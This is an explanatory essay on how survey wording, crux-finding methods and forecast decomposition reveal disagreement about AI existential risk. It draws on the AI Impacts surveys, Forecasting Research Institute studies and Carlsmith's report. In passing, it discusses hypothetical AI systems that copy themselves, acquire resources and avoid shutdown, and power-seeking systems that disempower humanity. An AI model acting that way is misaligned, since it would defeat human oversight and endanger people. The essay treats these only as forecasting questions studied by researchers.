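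His reason for pooling is partly practical. Writers who could cite both dates seem to favor the earlier one, for HLMI. Of 20 academic articles citing the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. A more recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that different framings produce substantially different results, yet its section on expert surveys cites the HLMI date of 2047 without the FAOL date.

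Whether 2073 is a better summary depends on why the answers differ. If the wordings push people in opposite directions from one underlying belief, averaging should cancel some of the error. If the wordings made people think of different events, 2073 is an average of two forecasts and doesn't describe either event. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in this step. He admits in a footnote that part of the spread comes from the framings, and that purists might therefore call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

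In his charts, the probabilities that respondents gave FAOL for 2080 and 2100 form big clusters near zero and near 100 percent, which he describes as extreme polarisation. A single smooth spread of dates can produce the same pattern, so the clusters alone don't establish that experts form two camps. Suppose that people's central dates for FAOL follow a bell curve centred on 2090 with a standard deviation of 40 years, and that each person's uncertainty about the date has a standard deviation of 10 years. About 37 percent of them would put the chance of FAOL by 2090 below 10 percent, another 37 percent would put it above 90 percent, and only 5 percent would put it between 40 and 60 percent.

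The HLMI answers show no strong split in any year, which is further evidence that researchers do not form two camps. The groups given the two wordings were drawn at random from the same researchers, so if the profession were divided between people who think machines will soon do everything and people who think they never will, the division should appear under both wordings.

### Versions of the extinction question

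Every respondent who finished the 2023 survey answered two kinds of question about disaster. One asked about five long-run outcomes of HLMI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other, given in one of three versions, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts gives the medians.

| Event | Median (percent) |
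|---|---|
| HLMI has extremely bad long-run outcomes | 5 |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5 |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10 |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5 |

Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. The 51 percent must come from the question about control, because its median answer was 10 percent, which means at least half of respondents answered 10 percent or more.

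Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet it got the higher median. Describing a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable. The question about losing control is also awkwardly worded, and some people may have taken it to ask how likely extinction would be if humans did lose control, which should get a higher answer.

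The doubling of the median makes this effect look bigger than it is. Answers bunch at round numbers, and few people write 7 or 8 percent. If 49 people in 100 answer 10 percent or more and most of the others answer 5 or less, the median can be 5 percent. It then doubles if two of the others switch to 10.

Other differences between the versions needn't be errors. One reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* points out that a 100-year limit should lower the answer for anyone who thinks much of the danger lies further off, though the reader finds that belief far-fetched. Another suggests that people could, without contradicting themselves, give disempowerment a higher probability than extremely bad outcomes if some of them think disempowerment would be good.

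AI Impacts concludes that a median of at least 5 percent is robust because it appears in every version of the question. This does show that the result doesn't depend on one particular phrase. But every version mentions extinction and requires a percentage as the answer, so comparing them can't show what would happen if either feature changed.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

AI Impacts describes an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute told members of the public how likely some rare events are (lightning, for instance, kills about 1 person in 300,000), then asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the ordinary format. A reduction of six orders of magnitude would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

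The experiment changed the answer format and added examples at the same time. The "1 in X" format makes it easy to write a tiny number, whereas people tend to enter whole numbers from 0 to 100 in a percentage box. The examples also give people a comparison for extinction, and nearly everyone who sees lightning listed at 1 in 300,000 is likely to answer near or below that figure. A comparison with a common danger might have raised the answers. To separate the effects, a researcher would need four random groups, covering both formats with and without the examples.

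AI Impacts doubts that its respondents' 5 percent means a tiny risk. People who think the risk is one in a million and feel obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1. Many respondents also wrote 10 or 50, and it would be strange if all of those meant tiny numbers too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the version without a time limit or a named cause. The researchers' mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, a distribution that rounding up from one in a million couldn't produce.

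AI Impacts also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. If 5 percent were a beginner's mistake, more thought should have corrected it. This is weaker evidence, because people who already consider the danger serious have more reason to think about it.

These arguments don't establish how AI researchers would respond to the "1 in X" format. Researchers are more used to probabilities than most people, which might make the effect smaller, but an effect that shrank from a factor of nearly a million to a factor of a hundred would still be large. A low answer wouldn't necessarily be more accurate either, because people choosing between one in a thousand and one in ten million may have no more idea what they mean by those numbers than people choosing between 1 and 5 percent.

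### A predicted share reported as a probability

The wording used to report answers can also be misleading. In November 2025, readers objected that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented LEAP panelists' predicted votes for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress as the probabilities of those scenarios. The institute then corrected its description.

A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* points out that an expert who is 51 percent confident that 30 percent of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30, and so should one who is 99 percent confident. An answer of 30 therefore doesn't show how confident the expert is, and it doesn't mean the expert gives the slow scenario a 30 percent chance.

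An expert's forecast of the share of a panel that will choose a scenario can differ greatly from the probability the expert gives that scenario. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and that the panel will be unanimous once the facts are known. The expert's best single guess for the share choosing the rapid scenario is zero, because the panel will most likely choose something else. If the expert reports an average over the possibilities instead, the answer is 23 percent. Another expert may be certain that the panel will split and that exactly 23 percent will choose the rapid scenario. That expert also answers 23 percent but sees no chance that the panel as a whole will call progress rapid.

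The share of a vote and the probability of a scenario are different quantities with different correct answers, so this wasn't a framing effect. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided the difficulty by asking when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. That event can have a probability because most of the panel will either agree by a given date or not.

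### The greatest worry and the perspective of the questions

In a University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked over 4,000 AI researchers to name their greatest worry about AI, without giving them a list of options. Only 3 percent named existential risk. At first, this seems to contradict the AI Impacts results, in which the median probability was 5 percent.

The two questions measure different things. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance and AI-generated misinformation is nearly certain may well name misinformation as the greater worry. If every researcher held those opinions and ranked the dangers that way, the median probability of extinction would be 5 percent and nobody would name extinction first. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have had a similar mixture of concerns. More than half of them thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern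 was warranted about misinformation, authoritarian control, inequality and several other dangers.

An open question also records what comes to mind unprompted, whereas a direct question about extinction makes everyone consider it. So the 3 percent is evidence of what researchers pay attention to. It may also reflect how they treat their own probabilities. A person who multiplied each danger's probability by the harm it would do could easily rank a 5 percent chance of extinction above everything else. Most researchers evidently don't rank their worries that way, perhaps because the danger feels remote or because they have little confidence in the number.

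The samples may differ as well. AI Impacts points out that the London survey had a response rate of only 4 percent, well below its own survey's, and that the London researchers apparently excluded 20 percent of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts has an interest in the comparison, and the two surveys could have produced different results even if both samples were representative.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because many of its questions approached AI from the point of view of people who fear it will end humanity. On this view, repeated questions about superhuman machines and extinction make both seem more plausible to respondents.

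AI Impacts replies that such concerns misunderstand what the survey contains. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, and very few people quit when extinction came up. The low dropout is good evidence against the suspicion that sceptics left halfway through, but it doesn't show that the questions had no influence on the people who stayed. The software chose at random who saw the everyday risks first, so AI Impacts could better test for this influence by checking whether those people gave lower probabilities of extinction at the end.

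Dietterich's refusal also illustrates how wording can change who answers. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take the survey to say why. Only 12 did, and two of them cited consequences they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI progress or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve people are too few to show how common that attitude is, but if it is common, random assignment won't correct for it, because the software assigns versions only to people who agree to take part.

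### How large the error is

News reports on surveys often give a margin of error, which covers only random sampling error. About a quarter of the AI Impacts respondents, roughly 660 people, answered the extinction question about control. For a share near 50 percent, a sample of that size has a margin of about 4 points either way. The share of respondents who gave a probability of 10 percent or more varied by 13 points between questions. Ten times as many respondents would reduce the margin to just over 1 point, but the 13-point range would remain.

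The error is more serious for dates. Among people who answered in years, 85 percent of those asked when HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of arriving said within 50 years. The median answer to the same question about FAOL was 70 years. A typical answer about FAOL would therefore have been an outlier among the answers about HLMI. For extinction, the effect of wording is small compared with the disagreement between people, at least when everyone answers in percentages. The median varies between 5 and 10 percent across wordings, while individual answers to a single version range from 0 to 100 percent.

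Comparisons between groups or years are more reliable than the medians themselves, provided that everyone answers the same question, because an error that affects both sides equally cancels out. In 2023, even the question format that produced later forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, although no one can say with confidence what date they expected.

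Wording can distort comparisons between surveys that ask different questions. The AI experts in the XPT gave a median probability of 3 percent to extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI Impacts respondents gave 5 percent to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. Those medians are 2 points apart, but the median answers to two versions of the AI Impacts question differ by 5 points. The gap between the surveys is therefore too small to show that the XPT experts, who spent months on the question, worry less than the AI Impacts respondents, who spent a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire.

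## Cruxes and structured debate between opposed forecasters

A survey can show that one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, but not what either would have to learn to change their mind. To find out, some researchers have brought together people with opposing views and asked them to identify what that would be.

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast on the main question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. If U is the main question and C is the other question, C is a crux for someone who is unsure of its answer and for whom P(U | C) ≠ P(U | not C). For two people who disagree, the most useful crux is one that matters to both and whose answer would probably bring their forecasts closer together.

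People can disagree strongly about a question that isn't a crux for either of them. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two opposed groups whether, by 2030, the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release. The median forecast was 80 percent in the group worried about AI and 10 percent in the sceptical group. But for the median member of either group, learning the answer would not have changed their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

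The answers to other questions would change only one side's estimates. One question in the same study was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would by 2030 halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned forecaster's estimate would fall from about 25 percent to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would not change.

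### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure for finding a crux that two people share.

1. The two people find a claim that one believes and the other doesn't.
2. They make it precise enough to be sure that they disagree about the same thing.
3. Each separately lists the beliefs that their position depends on, meaning those that would change their mind about the claim if they turned out to be false.
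4. They compare lists and look for a statement that one believes, the other rejects, and both positions depend on. This is the double crux.
5. Each imagines discovering that they were wrong about that statement and checks whether they would really change sides.
6. They discuss the statement instead of the original claim, and start again if it proves just as hard to settle.

Suppose Ana thinks a company should let anyone download its AI model and Ben thinks it shouldn't. If both positions depend on whether criminals could cheaply remove the model's safeguards, Ana and Ben can look at tests of the safeguards instead of arguing about openness. If Ben's real objection is that the company would lose money, the safeguards are a crux only for Ana, and no test of them will change Ben's mind.

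The procedure works best for yes-or-no beliefs that depend on one main reason. A probability forecast, such as 20 percent, usually depends on many considerations, each of which might shift it by a few points, so forecasters need a way to find and measure partial cruxes.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute looks for partial cruxes through interviews. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the method with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewer first asks for the person's probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The person then brainstorms events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would considerably change that probability. They choose one they consider at least 10 percent likely, describe it in more detail, and give their probability of extinction if it happened. Assuming it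 has happened, they repeat the process for a later date, such as 2050, and then for a third. The result is a chain of events, usually more alarming at each step, with a revised forecast for each.

An hour's conversation tends to produce ideas like "major progress in interpretability", which are too vague to score. A team of writers turns each idea into a question with exact conditions and adjusts any threshold that would make the answer obvious in advance. One finished question asks, among other things, whether by 2030 AI systems will have frozen the assets of at least 1 percent of some country's population for over a year. Forecasters then estimate how likely each event is and how it would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers rank the questions by how much they expect the answers to change that forecast, and build a summary tree from the highest-ranked ones.

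The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated 13 of them alongside ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative about extinction than any of the ten. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The comparison favored the interview questions, since the platforms' users hadn't chosen theirs to shed light on extinction. Even the best interview question, which asks whether by 2050 AI will have caused large-scale deaths and the response will have been ineffective, would remove only about 6 percent of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on one of those platforms, now collects forecasts on four of the most informative questions.

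### Measuring a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues measure cruxes in two ways. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects the answer to a crux question to change their forecast. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts.

Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

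Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the true chance is p, then D(p‖q) is how much better, on average, someone who says p will score than someone who says q. Value of information averages this over the two possible answers to the crux:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C)‖P(U))

For value of discrimination, the disagreement between forecasts a and b is G(a, b) = D(a‖b) + D(b‖a), which simplifies to the difference between the two probabilities times the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. Then:

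VOD = G now − [p × G if C + (1 − p) × G if not C]

Here p is a joint probability for the crux, which the researchers calculate from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive, meaning the two people should disagree less once they know the answer, and divergent if its VOD is negative.

Take a sceptic and a concerned forecaster with these views.

| | Chance of the crux (percent) | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Catastrophe overall |
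|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Concerned forecaster | 50 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Gap (points) | 30 | 26 | 9.75 | 19 |

With logarithms to base 10, the value of information is 0.0037 for the sceptic and 0.0141 for the concerned forecaster. These numbers are hard to interpret alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide each by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens, which is the most that any question could be worth to that person. This maximum is 0.024 for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and 0.217 for someone who puts it at 20 percent. The crux is therefore worth 15 percent of the maximum to the sceptic and 6.5 percent to the concerned forecaster. In absolute terms it is worth nearly four times as much to the concerned forecaster, but it removes a larger share of the sceptic's uncertainty because the sceptic has much less to begin with.

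The sceptic puts the odds of the crux at 1/4, and the concerned forecaster puts them at 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 1/2, or a probability of one in three. Disagreement is 0.265 now, and would be 0.263 if the crux happened and 0.161 if it didn't. Weighted by that probability, the expected disagreement is 0.195. The value of discrimination is the difference, 0.070, so learning whether the crux happens should remove about 26 percent of the disagreement.

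A question can also be useless as a crux if its answer wouldn't change the forecast. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code for the study, a participant with the alias Eve saw a 15 percent chance of AI-driven cyberattacks that met certain conditions, but put the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent whether they happened or not.

### Why the ranking of cruxes can change

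In the example, the concerned forecaster's estimate is now 19 points above the sceptic's and 20 times as high. If the crux happens, the gap grows to 26 points but the ratio falls to 7.5. If it doesn't happen, the gap falls to about 10 points but the ratio doubles to 40. Whether an answer to the crux brings two forecasters closer together can therefore depend on whether their disagreement is measured as a difference or a ratio.

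The expected result also depends on whose probability of the crux is used. The table below shows the two outcomes weighted in three ways, with an ordinary average for points and a geometric average for ratios.

| Probability of the crux | Expected gap (points) | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's 20 percent | 13 | 29 |
| Concerned forecaster's 50 percent | 18 | 17 |
| Joint 33 percent | 15 | 23 |
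| Gap today, for comparison | 19 | 20 |

In points, the crux is convergent whichever probability is used. As a ratio, it is convergent only with the concerned forecaster's.

Each forecaster mainly expects the other to move. If a forecaster is coherent, the probability-weighted average of their possible future forecasts must equal their present one. The concerned forecaster therefore expects to stay at 20 percent on average and expects the sceptic to rise from 1 percent to about 2. The sceptic, who expects to stay at 1 percent on average, expects the concerned forecaster to fall from 20 percent to 14. One sceptic noticed this principle halfway through the study. They thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They realised that their forecast must already be too low and raised it tenfold.

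The choice of scale can also reverse how two questions rank for a single person. Suppose someone's forecast is 20 percent. On the first question, yes and no are equally likely, and a yes would raise the forecast to 26 percent while a no would lower it to 14. On the second, a yes has a 10 percent chance and would lower the forecast to 2 percent, while a no would raise it to 22. The first question moves the forecast by 6 points on average and the second by only 3.6. But the second has the higher value of information, 0.0071 against 0.0049, because a logarithmic measure gives a lot of weight to a fall from 20 percent to 2. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18.

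Rankings changed in the real data as well. One crux was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It ranked eighth for the sceptics by value of information, but second as a share of the maximum. It also ranked second by value of information when the researchers combined the sceptics' conditional forecasts with the concerned group's probability of the crux. The median sceptic gave that finding a 1 percent chance and the median concerned participant 25 percent, so the concerned group expected the sceptics to be more surprised than the sceptics themselves expected to be.

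### Eight weeks of debate

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the XPT, in which experts and superforecasters had argued for months and barely converged. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Risk Analysis*, describes the study, and its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

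The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) whose XPT forecasts of extinction from AI were below 1 percent. They also recruited 11 people they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. This second group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that left the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

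Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays that make the case for AI risk and questioned researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that deserved about ten minutes' thought each, and gave four questions a fuller treatment of about an hour.

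| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (percent) | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.0001 to 2 |
| Concerned participants | 25 | 20 | 2.4 to 55 |

After two months, every sceptic's forecast was still lower than every concerned participant's. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the response to AI from governments or the public, which had grown stronger after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed theirs to correct a typing error.

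The groups still disagreed when the question allowed for survivors. Their median probabilities of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years were 1 percent and 32 percent.

#### The cruxes they found

The table shows some of the highest-ranked questions with a 2030 deadline. The second and third columns give the value of information to the median member of each group, as a share of the maximum. The last column gives the share of disagreement that the answer should remove for the median of the 121 possible pairs of opponents.

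| By 2030 | Concerned (percent) | Sceptics (percent) | Disagreement removed (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.4 | 0 | −10.3 |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5 percent or more | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
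| Top superforecasters are over 90 percent sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The groups' other informative questions had little in common, so an answer that mattered a great deal to one group would often have mattered little to the other. The concerned group cared most about alignment, while the sceptics cared about lethal technology and visible misbehaviour by AI systems, such as interference in an election.

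The question of whether evaluators will find dangerous abilities was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its short and long versions together. In one typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, Blake started at 0.2 percent and Yael at 22.9 percent. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake only to 0.22, widening the gap. If evaluators don't, Yael would drop to 19.4 percent. Weighted by the pair's joint probability, the gap should shrink by about 5 percent, or roughly one point. Using Yael's own 31.5 percent chance that evaluators will find the abilities, it shouldn't shrink at all, because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average and Blake hardly moves either way.

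Even this crux has practical problems. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the conditions confusing. The reader also thought that one of them would be far harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware, because people would need a team of engineers to do the same thing.

On a longer-term question, participants disagreed about both the likelihood of rapid economic growth and what it would mean for the risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, against 2 percent for the median sceptic. Ten participants said the risk would be higher if such growth occurred, eight said lower and four saw no effect, with both groups split. Some thought the growth would be a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought it would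 mean that AI powerful enough to be dangerous had arrived.

It isn't surprising that the cruxes explained so little. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1 percent can't coherently see more than a 10 percent chance of it ever rising to 1 percent, because the present forecast would then have to be higher. The 2030 deadline also left 70 years in which most of the danger might appear. And since the study had only 11 people in each group, the exact ranking of the cruxes is uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants, a few questions stayed near the top, but much of the order below them was noise.

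### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years: extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When a severe outcome happens | Concerned median (percent) | Sceptic median (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 | 7.6 |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3 | 12 |
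| 2200 to 3023 | 1 | 20 |
| At any time before 3023 | 40 | 30 |

The sceptics' median for the whole thousand years was 30 percent. Their medians for the separate periods add up to about 40 percent, because medians for parts need not add up to the median for the whole. The sceptics evidently did not think that AI was harmless, and much of their disagreement with the concerned group was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. In follow-up calls and written reasons, sceptics explained that a long tail of important tasks might still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might decide not to use the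 most powerful systems widely.

The final figures of 30 and 40 percent cover a longer list of outcomes and a longer period than the original forecasts, and the table allows a rough separation of the two effects. With milder disasters added to the list but the deadline kept at 2100, the concerned median is less than five times the sceptics', compared with well over a hundred times for existential catastrophe. The wider list therefore accounts for most of the convergence in ratio terms. In percentage points, however, it increases the gap from about 20 to 27, and the groups converge only when the period is extended to a thousand years, which reduces the gap to 10.

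Agreement about the year 3023 would also do little to settle what to do now. Someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 can reasonably leave much of the work to later generations, who will know more about the technology, but someone who expects it before 2100 can't.

### When rational people must agree

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people can't agree to disagree about the probability of an event if they meet three conditions. They must start with a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence. They must update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. And their current probabilities for the event must be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Those probabilities must then be equal, even if the two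 people have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side two times out of three. Ana privately sees one flip land heads and says there is a 67 percent chance that the coin favours heads. Ben sees another flip land tails and says 33 percent. Each can work out what the other saw. The two flips cancel out, so both move to 50 percent. But if Ben had thought at the start that there was only a 10 percent chance of the coin favouring heads, and both knew this, they could still work out each other's flips, but they would end up at 50 and 10 percent. More talk wouldn't bring them closer, because they would have no evidence left to share.

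Of the assumptions in Aumann's agreement theorem, the adversarial collaboration came closest to meeting common knowledge. Participants could read each other's forecasts and reasons and question each other about them, but no real conversation can guarantee common knowledge in Aumann's sense.

The forecasts fit Bayesian updating less well. The researchers had to drop 13 forecasts, or 2 percent of the total, because they were logically incoherent. They also asked participants twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The median answer among concerned participants was 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought and 17 percent after about an hour. Mistakes like these make forecasts noisy, but they can't easily explain why one group's forecasts stayed more than a hundred times higher than the other's.

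The assumption that both groups shared a prior failed most clearly. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and reasoned that humanity would die out only if many things went wrong in a short time. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and reasoned that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive something smarter than itself. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

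One could object that such outlooks aren't really priors. A forecaster who has watched many predicted disasters fail to happen has learned from that, and so has a researcher who has watched AI surpass one expert forecast after another. On that view, the two groups did have different evidence, but they had gathered it over whole careers and couldn't easily put it into a forum post. Aumann's theorem would then still apply in principle, but eight weeks would be far too short to reach agreement.

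### Why argument moved so few people

After the XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of scattered discussion wasn't enough to absorb them. The adversarial collaboration partly tested this idea, and its results count against it. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group had written. The researchers judged the match themselves, and people can list an argument without appreciating its strength. But if lack of exposure were the main obstacle, 80 hours in the collaboration should have moved the median sceptic by more than two hundredths of a percentage point.

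Selection probably matters more. The organisers picked sceptics from people who had given low forecasts in the XPT, so anyone the tournament had persuaded of a large risk would not have qualified. They picked concerned participants partly for their ability to present the case for concern clearly, which suggests that these participants had settled on their views long ago. The study is good evidence that argument seldom converts committed people, but much weaker evidence about experts in the middle. It also had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating, so nobody can tell whether the sceptics contributed to even the concerned group's small decline.

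Alternatively, the participants may have been right not to move much. Someone who already knows the other side's best arguments has little reason to change their forecast on hearing them again. That fits the concerned group, who attributed more of their changes to political events than to anything a sceptic said. It fits the sceptics less well, since several of them had to read the main case for AI risk as preparation.

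Social loyalty may also play a part, since each group's top crux was the opinion of its own peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. The forecasts can't separate the two motives, but they do show how little the groups trusted each other. Someone who thinks the other side reasons badly will expect it to change its mind for bad reasons too, and seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question would have ignored a large drop in worry among alignment researchers.

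Differing worldviews seem to explain the overall pattern best. They explain why two groups could agree that very capable AI is coming this century but give such different chances of catastrophe, and why sceptics asked for demonstrations where concerned participants were content with theory. But "worldview" is partly a label for whatever the other explanations leave out, and the researchers say they don't know why people come to trust one kind of reasoning over another. Researchers could test the explanation better by recruiting people with moderate forecasts as well as extreme ones, and randomly assigning them either to debate or only to follow the news.

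Most of the questions will have answers by the end of 2030, and researchers can then compare how far participants move with how far they said they would. There is already one reason to doubt that the two will match. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but some of them lowered their forecasts substantially when politicians began to pay attention to AI in the spring of 2023.

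## Locating a disagreement by breaking a forecast into parts

Even the best crux in the adversarial collaboration would remove only about 5 percent of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. Another way to find what divides two people is to take the forecast itself apart. As in Bates's argument, a researcher divides the event into a chain of steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, but then compares different people's answers to each step. For three steps, the chance of the whole chain is

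P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose Cara's answers to the separate steps multiply to 16 percent and Ravi's to 0.3 percent. Cara's forecast is then about 53 times Ravi's, which is also the product of the ratios between their answers at each step. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so we can calculate how much each step contributes to the gap.

| Step | Cara (percent) | Ravi (percent) | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of gap (percent) |
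|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 7 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.70 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 8 | 0.90 | 52 |
| Whole chain | 16 | 0.3 | 53 | 1.73 | 100 |

Cara and Ravi have little reason to argue about step A. This would be less clear in percentage points, because the effect of changing one answer would depend on which others had already been changed. If Ravi adopted only Cara's answer to step A, his total would rise by 0.1 points, from 0.3 to 0.4 percent. If he had already adopted her answers to B and C, the same change would add 4 points, from 12 to 16 percent.

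### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It sets out six premises that together lead to AI systems permanently disempowering humanity by 2070. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith's own probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10 percent.

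Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report and give their own probability for each premise. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists twelve reviewers' answers. Their overall probabilities range from about one in five million to more than 77 percent, with a median of about 3 percent. Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise.

| Premise, supposing the earlier ones | Carlsmith (percent) | Nine reviewers (percent) | Share of disagreement (percent) |
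|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build such systems affordably | 65 | 25 to 90 | 20 |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80 | 20 to 90 | 2 |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40 | 0.1 to 80 | 25 |
| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 10 to 90 | 17 |
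| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40 | 0.5 to 95 | 25 |
| Catastrophe: this loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95 | 50 to 98 | 11 |

The last column extends the calculation for Cara and Ravi to a whole group. On a logarithmic scale, each reviewer's total is the sum of six numbers, one for each premise, so the variance of the totals can be divided among the premises. A premise's share is its covariance with the total (a measure of how much the two rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the totals.

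That column leaves out the philosopher David Thorstad, whose total was by far the lowest. He gave alignment difficulty 0.1 percent and disempowerment 0.5 percent, and including him raises those premises' shares to 48 and 36 percent. With so few reviewers the exact shares mean little, but these two premises have the largest shares with or without him. Timelines matter less than their prominence in public debate suggests.

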